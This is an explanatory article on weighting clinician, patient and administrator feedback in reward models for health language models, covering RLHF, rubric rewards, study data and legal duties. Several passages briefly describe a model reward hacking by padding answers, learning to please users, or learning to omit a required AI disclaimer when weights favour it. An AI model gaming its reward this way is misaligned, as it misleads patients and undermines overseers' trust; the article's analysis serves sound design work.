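# Weighting feedback from clinicians, patients and administrators in reward models for health language models

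## What is a multi-stakeholder reward model?

A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a language model's answer. Developers train it on human judgements of many answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A multi-stakeholder reward model is a reward model, or a set of them, trained on judgements from more than one stakeholder group. In health care, the main groups are clinicians, patients and the administrators who run the hospital, clinic or insurer that uses the language model.

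Clinicians, patients and administrators want different things from an answer. Clinicians look for clinical validity: whether the answer is medically correct, complete and safe for the patient. Patients look for an answer they can trust and for communication clarity, which means the intended reader can understand the answer and act on it. Administrators look for operational compliance, which means the answer meets the organisation's legal, documentation and workflow requirements. Training requires a single score for each answer, and a group's stakeholder weight is how much its opinion counts towards that score. Developers can set these weights without realising it, for example by having only clinicians rate the answers, which gives patients a weight of zero.

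Many patients already ask language models about their health. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In a KFF (2026) poll earlier in the year, 32% of adults had turned to AI for advice on their physical or mental health in the past twelve months. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% ever do so for at least one of eight listed reasons. Some of these uses resemble a consultation. In KFF's earlier poll, 19% of adults had used AI to explain test results or a diagnosis, and 16% to help decide whether to seek care. Of those who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For some of the others, the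 model's answer may have been the only advice they got.

### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to train a language model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is easiest to follow with a single group of raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the procedure that later work followed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Each pair of answers in a ranking gives one preference comparison, which is a rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers therefore yields six comparisons, and a ranking of nine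 yields 36.

Comparisons have an advantage over marks out of ten, since two raters can use a scale quite differently and still agree on which answer is better. But a choice is not yet a score. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, bridges the gap. It assumes that each answer has some underlying strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths imperfectly. If two answers have scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 is

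P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Suppose answer 1 scores 1.5 and answer 2 scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^−1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that about 73 out of 100 raters would choose answer 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model and replace the final layer, which produces words, with one that produces a single number. They then adjust the model until its scores fit the raters' choices. For each comparison, they compute a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked answer 1 and 1.31 if the rater picked answer 2. Lowering the total penalty over thousands of comparisons raises the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones.

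The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 give the same 73%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that adding a constant to every score changes nothing. This is harmless with one group of raters, but with two, a score of 2 from a model of clinicians' choices can't be meaningfully compared with a score of 2 from a model of patients' choices until both are put on a common scale, a step called normalisation.

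The scores also reflect what the raters thought they were judging. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which the InstructGPT researchers considered high for such a complex task. But the criteria could still conflict, such as when a user asked for something harmful. The researchers prioritised helpfulness to the user in training, and truthfulness and harmlessness in their final evaluation. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) criticise another influential project that let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They also point to experiments in which raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical. A reward model trained on such ratings would reproduce that preference, which would be dangerous when a user asks about drug doses.

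### From scores to a trained model

In RLHF, the language model is called the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing answers. The policy writes an answer to a question, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model's scores take the place of human ratings on questions the raters never saw. OpenAI did this with 31,000 prompts and no further human ratings.

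A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, so a policy trained hard enough to score well will raise its score without improving what the score was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models built on preferences tend to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. If raters preferred longer answers, the policy can raise its score by padding its answers.

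The usual precaution is to charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. What training actually maximises is

score − β × ln(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

averaged over many answers. The developer chooses β. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start costs the policy 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23 points, and the change pays only if the answer's score is high enough to cover the cost. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. It also limits how far any group's feedback can change the model, however large that group's weight.

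### Rubrics as a source of reward

Besides comparisons, the other common source of reward, especially in recent medical work, is the rubric, a written list of criteria that are each worth points. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no single checkable answer, such as most health advice.

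Gunjal and colleagues give the simplest version. A second language model, the judge, checks whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. They set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. For example, a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might ask whether she may take ibuprofen. A short rubric might give credit for warning of bleeding (essential), suggesting a safer painkiller to ask about (important) and explaining how the drugs interact (optional). An answer that gives the warning and the explanation but no alternative earns 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65.

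To test the idea, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model on about 20,000 medical prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, the judge scored them, and training favoured the answers that scored better than the others in their batch. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, the best rubric method outperformed training with a judge that gave marks from 1 to 10 by up to 31% in relative terms. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question.

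The best-performing method showed the judge the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential", and asked for one overall mark instead of using the weighted formula above. Gunjal and colleagues found the fixed formula easier to interpret but more brittle. A hospital that wants to set weights openly can use the formula to show exactly how much patients' views count, which it can't do with the judge's overall mark.

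Weighting criteria equally still involves a choice, because the number of criteria on a topic affects how much that topic counts. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed physician-written rubrics into 29 reusable criteria and used them as a training reward. For each question, a judge selects the relevant criteria, and the reward is their plain average, with +1 for each good feature present and −1 for each bad one. If eight of the ten selected criteria concerned medical content and two concerned clarity, medical content would count four times as much as clarity, even though no one had explicitly set that ratio.

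### What each group can judge

*Aligning Large Language Models with Healthcare Stakeholders* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews what different groups want from language models in medicine. Clinicians want help with reasoning and paperwork, patients want to understand and manage their illness, and payers want to check clinical records before they authorise claims. The paper also treats medical educators as a group. What a group wants is distinct from what it can judge, and groups also give feedback in different forms.

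Clinicians can tell whether an answer is right, and they usually give feedback by comparing answers or editing them. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with 111 physicians on 7,034 pairs of answers to real medical questions. Three physicians independently chose the better answer in each pair, and the majority decided. A language model then drafted a rubric to fit that choice. One physician corrected the draft, and another checked the corrections and could send the rubric back for another round. Training on the result raised a small open model's score on HealthBench's hardest questions from 5.2% to 22.9%. An edit is more informative than a comparison because it shows what was wrong and what would have been right, but it takes expert time. The physicians worked 632 hours in total, which cost only about $15,000 at $24 an hour but would cost far more where physicians charge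 more.

Only patients can report whether they understood an answer, whether it addressed their actual worry and whether they could do what it recommended. They usually give feedback through a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a short survey. These ratings are easy to collect and plentiful, but KFF polls suggest two reasons to interpret them cautiously. Among people who had used AI for physical health advice, 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but only 19% were very satisfied. If patients rate single answers similarly, a thumbs-up will do little to distinguish good answers from passable ones. Also, 44% of all adults had little or no confidence that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. A patient's approval is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than that it is clear.

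Administrators can judge whether an answer includes a required notice, is recorded properly and sends the patient to the right department. They have two main methods. An auditor can mark a sample of answers against a checklist, which allows for judgement but covers few answers and provides feedback late. A rule check is a small program that tests every answer for something definite. *CURE-Med* (2026), a project on medical reasoning in several languages, includes rule checks in its reward. It combines a mark between 0 and 1 for medical correctness with two automatic checks, each scored 0 or 1, for whether the answer is in the language of the question and whether it follows the required format. Rule checks are fast and consistent, but an answer can easily contain every required sentence and still be of no use to the reader.

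### One question, three replies

These judgements can differ, as the warfarin question shows. Suppose the patient sends it through her hospital's portal. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* describes AI inside many patient portals, where it can handle scheduling or prescription refills and leave complex messages to clinicians. A question about mixing two drugs is harder than a refill request, though it may seem just as routine to the patient. The model could send any of three replies.

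Reply A is thorough and technical. It explains how ibuprofen adds to the bleeding risk from warfarin, mentions her clotting tests, lists warning signs and discusses other painkillers. Reply B is short and plain. It tells her not to take ibuprofen with warfarin, because it can cause serious bleeding, and to ask about a safer painkiller. Reply C follows the hospital's template. It says the message is automated and refers her to the care team, without saying whether ibuprofen is safe.

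Each group scores each reply, and the scores are normalised to a scale from 0 to 1. A group's component score is its normalised score before it is combined with the other groups' scores.

| Reply | Clinicians | Patients | Administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: thorough and technical | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B: short and plain | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| C: template and referral | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

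The numbers are invented, but they reflect plausible concerns. Clinicians mark B below A because B leaves out the warning signs of bleeding, and they mark C down because the patient might take the ibuprofen while she waits for a call. Patients find A hard to follow and C unhelpful. Administrators dislike A and B because both give individual drug advice outside the template. Each group ranks a different reply first, so which reply the model should learn to send depends on the rule for combining the groups' scores.

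### How far existing systems go

No published system appears to train a health model on real feedback from all three groups. The closest are PiPrO, a simulation from March 2026 with two groups, and the production system in *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which combines expert rubrics, user ratings and format rules. Most of the other work uses feedback from clinicians alone. Yang and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both base their rewards on physicians' judgements, even where the subject is administrative. For example, Lyu and colleagues worked with physicians to settle their principle for questions about insurance and paperwork, which is to separate what the law requires from what is common practice in the industry.

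*COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) compares how users, experts and developers judge a system that gives lifestyle advice through a diary app for cancer patients and survivors, and tracks where their judgements agree and differ. It uses this comparison for evaluation, not as a training reward. It also leaves out administrators, who would be accountable for the system in a hospital.

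## Where do clinicians and patients disagree about a good answer?

The warfarin example used invented scores, but researchers have also collected real ones. In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) had medical experts and patients rate the same answers to health questions. They drew 50 questions from MedQuAD, which holds questions and answers from US National Institutes of Health websites, and 50 from iCliniq, which holds questions that patients sent to an online consultation service, with the doctors' replies. The raters saw the physicians' answers and answers from several language models, without knowing which was which.

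Some of the models' answers followed a plain request for a formal, scientific reply. Others followed what the researchers call an empathy prompt, although it asks for short sentences and common words and never mentions feelings. The rest were rewrites of the physician's answer for a lay reader. Experts rated accuracy, style and precision of language from 1 to 5, and patients rated trust, comprehensibility and emotional tone on the same scale. The table shows some of the averages.

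| Collection and answer | Accuracy (experts) | Trust (patients) | Comprehensibility (patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQuAD: physician's answer | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| MedQuAD: rewritten by Mixtral | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| MedQuAD: rewritten by GPT-5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| iCliniq: physician's answer | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| iCliniq: Claude with the empathy prompt | 1.5 | 4.75 | 4.85 |
| iCliniq: rewritten by GPT-5 | 3.0 | 4.95 | 4.98 |

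On MedQuAD, experts gave the physicians' answers full marks, while patients found them hard to follow and didn't much trust them. On iCliniq, patients liked the physicians' answers but trusted Claude's slightly more, even though the experts considered Claude's inaccurate. A reward model trained only on those patients' ratings would have learned to score the less accurate answers higher.

The expert averages are weak evidence, however, because each probably comes from only two ratings. Barone and colleagues never give the number of experts, and they call the expert assessment "simulated" in one passage and human in the results. Two ratings that differ by one, two, three or four points have standard deviations (a measure of spread around the average) of 0.71, 1.41, 2.12 and 2.83, and every expert standard deviation in the results is either zero or one of these values. Claude's 1.5 would then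 be the average of a 1 and a 2. The rewritten iCliniq answers averaged 3.0 for accuracy with a standard deviation of 2.83, which would mean a 1 and a 5. If those ratings came from two experts, one strongly agreed that the answers were accurate and the other strongly disagreed. The results also contain at least one error, since an average of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 2.83 is impossible on a five-point scale. The gaps between experts and patients are plausible, but their size is not a sound basis for setting stakeholder weights.

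The two groups also answered different questions, as nobody asked the patients about accuracy or the experts about trust, so a gap between their scores could have several causes. Clinicians and patients may disagree about fact, meaning whether the answer is true and safe, or about wording, such as how much detail to include and what vocabulary and tone to use. Or they may accept the same facts and understand the same words but disagree about values, meaning which benefits are worth which risks, costs and inconveniences. Evidence can settle a disagreement about fact, and a better draft can often settle one about wording, but neither can settle one about values.

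### Disagreements about fact

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three models each write a short answer to 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions. Five physicians and ten lay people then rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The lay raters were about 25 years old on average, and most had or were studying for a degree, so they probably found the answers easier to understand than many patients would.

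| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Trustworthiness (lay) | Ease of understanding (lay) | Actionability (lay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.98 | 3.83 | 4.36 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.91 | 4.03 | 3.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 4.20 | 3.65 |

These models are now at least a generation old, so the ratings are more useful as evidence about the raters than about current AI. Lay people's trust in the three models followed the same order as physicians' ratings of their accuracy. But the physicians' accuracy scores spanned 0.54 points and the lay trust scores only 0.15, so the lay raters barely registered a difference that was clear to the physicians. For Gemini, individual answers that physicians found more accurate also tended to earn more lay trust, with a correlation of 0.47 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no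 relationship). The correlation was 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT, so lay trust was almost no guide to which of their answers physicians found accurate.

Physicians also disagreed among themselves, about as much as lay raters did. On a measure of reliability where 1 means perfect agreement, the physician panel scored 0.49 and the lay panel 0.50. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the subjectivity of the ratings. Five physicians were too few to produce a stable score for each answer.

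Clinicians also choose between answers on grounds other than accuracy. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a website where clinicians enter their own medical questions, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had made 1,571 choices and explained 153 of them. About a third of the explanations cited depth and detail, and about a fifth cited accuracy. When both answers are correct, clinicians have to choose on something else, so these figures don't mean that they care little about accuracy. But clinicians also tended to prefer answers with more bold text, even after the researchers allowed for length and other features of style. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may sometimes prefer an answer that is persuasive and wrong.

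Researchers disagreed about whether patients' approval is a sign of good care long before language models existed. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton and colleagues, 2012) analysed survey and death records for 51,946 American adults. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter spent more on health care, went into hospital more often and had a 26% higher risk of death during the follow-up period. Doctors may have pleased these patients by agreeing to tests and drugs they didn't need, and a model that learns to please its users could do the same. Alternatively, the most satisfied patients may have been sicker in ways the survey missed. By contrast, *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) covered 55 studies and found that better patient experience generally went with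 safer and more effective care.

Both findings are correlations, and neither transfers easily to ratings of a model's answers. Patients who judge months of care have seen whether staff listened to them and whether the treatment helped, while someone who rates an answer a minute after reading it can judge only the text. Even if Doyle and colleagues are right about health care in general, a thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer could still be poor evidence of clinical validity.

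When clinicians and patients disagree about a fact, averaging their scores is a mistake, because a dangerous drug combination is still dangerous even if patients liked the answer that recommended it. The claim needs checking against medical evidence, and if clinicians disagree among themselves, more of them need to review it. Lyu and colleagues took the majority view of three physicians for this reason, and the split between scores of 1 and 5 in Barone and colleagues' study shows why two are not enough.

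### Disagreements about wording

The clearest conflict in Afolabi and colleagues' study concerns ease of understanding. Physicians rated ChatGPT the most accurate and complete, but lay people found it the hardest to understand. Gemini was the easiest to read, but physicians rated it lowest. Among ChatGPT's own answers, ease of understanding also correlated negatively with accuracy (−0.37) and completeness (−0.38), but positively with logical consistency (+0.41). Lay readers seem to have had trouble with the amount of medical detail but not with careful reasoning. The researchers calculated 45 such correlations from only 30 answers, and eight were significant, compared with about two expected by chance.

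ChatGPT's answers were harder to read, but lay people gave them the highest score for actionability, which meant giving clear steps that they could take. Communication clarity includes both readability and actionability, so the preferred model depends on which one a survey measures. Patients would favour Gemini if asked only whether an answer was easy to read, and ChatGPT if asked whether they knew what to do next.

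Clinicians and patients may disagree partly because clinicians have a different reader in mind. In MedArena, clinicians mostly asked questions for their own work, where detail is valuable. For questions about documentation, 75% of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned depth and detail, while for questions about communicating with patients, 60% concerned presentation and clarity. These percentages are based on a small sample, since clinicians gave reasons for only 153 choices. Even so, a simple precaution would be to tell clinicians, before they rate an answer, who will read it. A clinician who marks down a short answer as incomplete might accept it if they knew it was for a worried patient.

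Clinicians and patients sometimes agree about wording. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from a public forum where licensed therapists reply, and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They asked 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists to rate the answers, without mentioning that some came from AI. Both groups rated the models' answers as clearer, more supportive and more respectful, and the therapists also rated them as more professionally acceptable. The therapist sample was small, and many of its results would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The researchers had also checked that none of the answers contained harmful content, which removed the cases where therapists would have had most reason to object.

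The same people were much less positive about relying on AI. About three quarters of the users said they would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend a language model for the kind of advice given in therapy. People can therefore approve of an answer without trusting its source. *What Makes a Good Doctor Response?* (Cosma, Dumitrache and Radoi, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which readers trusted the same medical advice less when it was labelled as AI. Blind ratings like Wang and colleagues' measure only the text, while feedback from a working chatbot also reflects what users think of AI.

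Cosma and colleagues analysed 77,334 patients' questions and doctors' replies on a Romanian telemedicine platform, and trained a model to predict which replies patients would give a thumbs-up. The best predictor was how often that patient had given a thumbs-up before, which makes the ratings a noisy measure of any single reply. Among features of the text, politeness and cautious phrasing had the strongest positive links with approval. Numbers, explicit recommendations and questions back to the patient had weaker positive links, while a more varied vocabulary went with less approval. All the correlations were small, and the largest, about 0.15, would account for roughly 2% of the variation in ratings. Cosma and colleagues did not measure medical accuracy, and they recommend treating the ratings as an incentive to write clearly and kindly.

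Readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from the length of words and sentences, seem to be a poor substitute for patients' ratings of clarity. By one such formula, the therapists' answers in Wang and colleagues' study were easier to read than the models' answers, yet both groups of raters found the models' answers clearer. In Barone and colleagues' study, physicians' answers needed about 11.5 years of US schooling on MedQuAD and 12.5 on iCliniq, but patients scored the iCliniq answers 4.7 for comprehensibility and the MedQuAD answers 2.1. The iCliniq doctors were replying to a particular person's question, which may have made their answers easier to follow than a general web page.

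The most direct way to resolve a disagreement about wording is to rewrite the answer, which can raise patients' scores without removing content that clinicians want. When Mixtral rewrote the MedQuAD answers, patients' trust rose from 2.5 to 4.5, the experts' accuracy score stayed at 5.0, and only their score for precision of language fell, from 5.0 to 4.5. The other four models' rewrites produced similar gains among patients, but the experts' scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.5 for accuracy and between 3.5 and 4.5 for precision.

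Rewriting was less worthwhile on iCliniq. Patients already rated their trust in the physicians' answers at 4.6, so even the best rewrite could add only 0.35. Barone and colleagues report ratings for four of the five models that rewrote these answers, and the accuracy score fell from 5.0 to 3.0 for all four, although 3.0 is probably the average of a 1 and a 5. If the pattern is real, a hospital should rewrite only the answers that patients struggle with.

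An accuracy score can fall because the rewrite dropped something important or because the expert disliked the simpler language. Barone and colleagues' other measurements can't show which happened. They used software to compare the overall meaning of each rewrite with the original and found a close match (0.84 to 0.93, where 1 is identical). But they note that this method can miss a wrong dose or a missing detail, the errors that matter most. A clinician would have to compare the two versions to find such errors.

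In the warfarin example, a rewrite of reply A that kept the warning signs of bleeding but used everyday words might satisfy both the clinicians and the patient. Training could encourage such answers by having clinicians judge whether the important content is there and patients judge whether they understood it. The exact stakeholder weights would then matter much less, because improving an answer for one group would not have to make it worse for the other.

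### Disagreements about values

The best measurements of how clinicians' and patients' values differ come from discrete choice experiments on drug treatments. Participants choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments that differ in features such as cost and side effects, and researchers estimate from these choices how much each feature matters to them. Because everyone sees the same descriptions, differences between groups mostly reflect what they value.

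*Patient versus physician preferences for lipid‐lowering drug therapy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to cholesterol-lowering drugs in China. The study surveyed 708 patients and 507 heart doctors, and analysed the answers of 627 and 420 after excluding people who rushed or contradicted themselves. Patients gave the most weight to the risk of liver damage (23.6% of the total importance), followed by whether the drug was a pill or an injection (19.2%) and how often they had to take it (18.8%). Doctors gave the most weight to how far the drug lowered cholesterol (33.5%), followed by the risks of liver damage (26.0%) and muscle damage (16.1%). They gave the least weight to whether the drug was a pill or an injection and how often patients had to take it.

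The published results can be used to estimate how each group would choose between two drugs with equal costs and side effects, an injection every two weeks that cuts cholesterol by 60% and a daily pill that cuts it by 35%. The average patient's scores for each feature add up to 0.43 for the injection and 0.82 for the pill, while the average physician's add up to 1.07 and 0.39. The same formula as in the Bradley–Terry model turns the differences in score into probabilities, so a typical patient would choose the pill about 60% of the time and a typical physician would choose the injection about 66% of the time.

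*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as a reason to keep the two groups' feedback separate, and comments that "Neither perspective is wrong". The physicians are right that the injection lowers cholesterol more, but the patients would have to inject themselves, and the drug won't help those who stop taking it.

A more recent experiment found a similar divide over diabetes drugs, this time centred on cost. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Any Difference in Preferences Between Patients and Physicians?*, surveyed 1,784 patients and 168 physicians in China. Patients gave monthly out-of-pocket cost 31.6% of the total importance, about twice as much as any other factor. Physicians cared most about the risk of dangerously low blood sugar (22.9%) and protecting the heart (21.9%). Patients were willing to pay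 277 yuan ($39) a month for a drug that protected the heart, whereas physicians thought 864 yuan ($121) was reasonable for patients to pay. A developer who asked physicians to rate answers on patients' behalf could build that misjudgement into the reward model.

Physicians sometimes judge patients' preferences accurately. In *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy* (2013), physicians' predictions of what patients would choose largely matched the answers patients gave in an earlier study. Both groups gave heavy weight to longer life expectancy. Perhaps physicians find it easier to predict patients' views when survival is at stake than when the choice depends on household budgets and daily routines, but three experiments on three diseases can't establish that.

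None of these participants rated a language model's answer, so the experiments show only that the two groups' values can differ on medical questions. That difference would still affect what a model should write. An answer about which cholesterol drug is best has to put some consideration first, and physicians and patients would often choose different ones. More evidence would not resolve the disagreement, since both groups had the same facts, and plainer language would not resolve it either.

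One remedy is for the model to explain that the injection lowers cholesterol more and that the pill is easier to take, then ask which matters more to the patient. Clinicians get an accurate account of the benefits, and patients get to apply their own priorities. Stakeholder weights are hardest to avoid when the model has to recommend one option or decide what to leave out, because someone must then decide whose priorities count for more.

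A single weight for "patients" groups together people who want different things. Zhang and colleagues found three groups among their patients, one of which cared mainly about avoiding injections. Xiang and colleagues found six, the largest of which (31% of patients) cared mostly about cost, while another (14%) cared mostly about how well the drug worked. An average of those two groups' preferences would describe neither group, so a model that can ask a patient about cost before it answers may serve both better than one trained on a carefully chosen weight.

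## What do administrators want from a health model, and is it a preference?

In the warfarin example, administrators gave the hospital's template reply 0.90, although it never told the patient whether she could take ibuprofen. They may have scored it highly because the law requires a notice that AI wrote the message, because the hospital has a standard for how staff handle and record drug questions, or because it wants to save nurses' time or avoid lawsuits. A single score doesn't show which of these reasons produced it, and they aren't equally binding. A hospital can reasonably give up some staff time for a clearer answer, but it can't drop a legally required notice because patients prefer the message without one.

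A legal duty isn't a preference, as a new California law shows. AB 1979 takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals and clinics may not use AI on its own to perform clinical work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) names a nurses' association as the bill's sponsor and lists the California Hospital Association and Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital and insurance group, among those who opposed the bill unless it was amended. That list concerns a July draft, and later changes may have won some of them over. Hospitals must comply whether or not they still oppose the law. An administrator who marks down an answer for breaking it is making a claim, possibly a mistaken one, about what the law requires.

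Administrators have preferences about quality and cost, but there is little direct evidence of what they would reward in a model's answer. It is unclear whether any developer has collected administrators' preference comparisons to train a health model.

### Legal duties

Since January 1, 2025, California clinics that use AI to write to patients about their health have had to tell them so (*State Member Board Briefs*, *Journal of Medical Regulation*, 2025). The law, *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)* (2024) in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, requires a disclaimer at the start of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. The message must also explain how to reach a person. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, and so is any message that a licensed professional has read and reviewed.

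Other rules limit what AI may do. According to the Medical Board of California, only a licensed human may practise medicine in the state, so AI may not diagnose or treat patients, and a prescription requires an appropriate examination first. AB 1979 will require reasonable steps so that clinicians can still exercise their own judgement when AI informs care. The law firm Sheppard, in *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), notes that AB 1979 allows reminders, patient education and help with finding information, as long as the task doesn't require a professional licence. The text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) bars insurers' AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, a decision that only a physician or another competent professional may make.

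Under US federal rules, whether health software counts as a medical device depends partly on who reads its output. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, explains when it considers such software a device in its nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A program that tells clinicians about known drug interactions generally isn't a device if they can check the basis for the warning themselves. Software that makes recommendations to patients is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules against some of it. The legal status of software that says "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin" can therefore depend on whether it is addressing a nurse or a patient.

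The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act are risk management, automatic logging, human oversight and technical documentation for systems it classes as high-risk. These duties don't apply yet, and an amendment has postponed them for many systems, as the law firm Orrick reports in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the new date for AI built into medical devices as August 2, 2028, a year later than before. Stand-alone systems for the high-risk uses the Act lists have until December 2, 2027.

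If a legal duty is only one component of a combined score, high scores on other components can outweigh a violation. Suppose the stakeholder weights are 0.4 for clinicians, 0.4 for patients and 0.2 for administrators, and leaving out the AI notice cuts the administrators' score from 0.9 to 0.1. The combined reward falls by 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If patients raise their score by more than 0.4 because the message now seems more personal, the total goes up, and training teaches the model to leave the notice out. A fixed rule that every answer must satisfy, whatever its other scores, prevents this.

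One objection to fixed rules is that much of the law is too vague to turn into a test. A program can check for a disclaimer, but it can't easily tell whether reply B, which warned the patient off ibuprofen, was patient education or treatment. A cautious hospital may therefore write too broad a rule and forbid any mention of a drug. Compliance officers' ratings could reflect how borderline a reply is. But their disagreements would be about what the law allows, and averaging ratings is a poor way to settle that, just as it is a poor way to settle whether two drugs are safe together. The hospital would do better to have its lawyers work through the hard cases, or ask the regulator, and then write a narrower rule.

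Many legal duties don't belong in the reward, because no wording of an answer can satisfy them. The law requires a human to decide whether an insurer denies care, so better phrasing can't make a model's denial lawful. Logging and technical documentation are also the organisation's job. The model doesn't need to learn to include the disclaimer either, because ordinary software can add it to every message after the model writes it.

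Privacy law affects the training data as well as the answers. California's medical privacy law generally forbids health care providers from using medical information for purposes that aren't necessary for care, unless the patient or another law allows it. A patient's question about warfarin reveals what they take, so a hospital that wants to train on patients' questions and ratings must first establish that it is allowed to.

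### Quality and documentation standards

Hospitals also set their own standards, and an administrator's judgement about these is closer to a preference. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, has used AI to grade doctors' notes since 2021. The grades cover completeness, conciseness, correctness, contingency planning (preparing for what the patient may need later) and clinical assessment (the reasoning about the diagnosis). The hospital reports that clinical assessment improved by up to 45% and contingency planning by up to 34% across four specialties. The share of admission and consultation notes that doctors wrote using a standard workflow rose from under 5% to over 75%, the hospital's target.

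NYU Langone's experience suggests that administrators can define quality in terms that AI can grade, and that doctors will change how they write in response. The evidence that AI feedback caused the gains is weaker, because the hospital combined it with dashboards and other safety measures. Doctors may also have learned to write in ways the AI grades highly. The grades went to doctors as feedback, so nobody knows what a language model would have learned from them.

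Very little in the hospital's list is specific to administrators. Correctness and clinical assessment are parts of clinical validity, and conciseness is mostly a matter of clarity. A developer who includes correctness in both the clinicians' score and the administrators' score counts it twice. Suppose the clinicians' score measures only correctness and has a weight of 0.5, while the administrators' score has a weight of 0.3 and correctness makes up a third of it. Correctness then has a total weight of 0.6, which may be sensible even though nobody chose it.

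Standards can also come from the people who use the notes. *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) started from about 22,000 patient encounters recorded by a commercial AI scribe, a system that drafts the clinical note for a visit. Clinicians had rated the notes from one to five stars and written comments, such as complaints about missing details. A language model turned the comments into yes-or-no questions, and the researchers merged duplicates and dropped questions that didn't apply to every visit. To test whether an AI judge could apply each question, they took ten notes that passed it, rewrote them so that they should fail, and dropped the question if the judge caught fewer than 70% of the rewritten notes.

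The final checklist had 25 questions about the note's assessment and plan. The researchers compared it with ten questions that a language model had written without seeing any feedback. In 109 pairs of notes that experts had compared, the preferred notes scored significantly higher on the feedback checklist but not on the other one. The feedback checklist also predicted star ratings with 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for the other. That second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the predictions relied on which questions matched a clinician's written comment, not on the note's score, and 25 questions have more chances to match than ten.

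These views come from clinicians rather than administrators, though there is probably some overlap. An example checklist in the paper includes whether the note records the patient's agreement to the plan and the reasons for any change in medication, which an auditor might want too. But a checklist built from complaints can contain only what the complainers noticed. A clinician is unlikely to complain about a missing detail that only the records department needs, so a hospital would have to ask that department separately.

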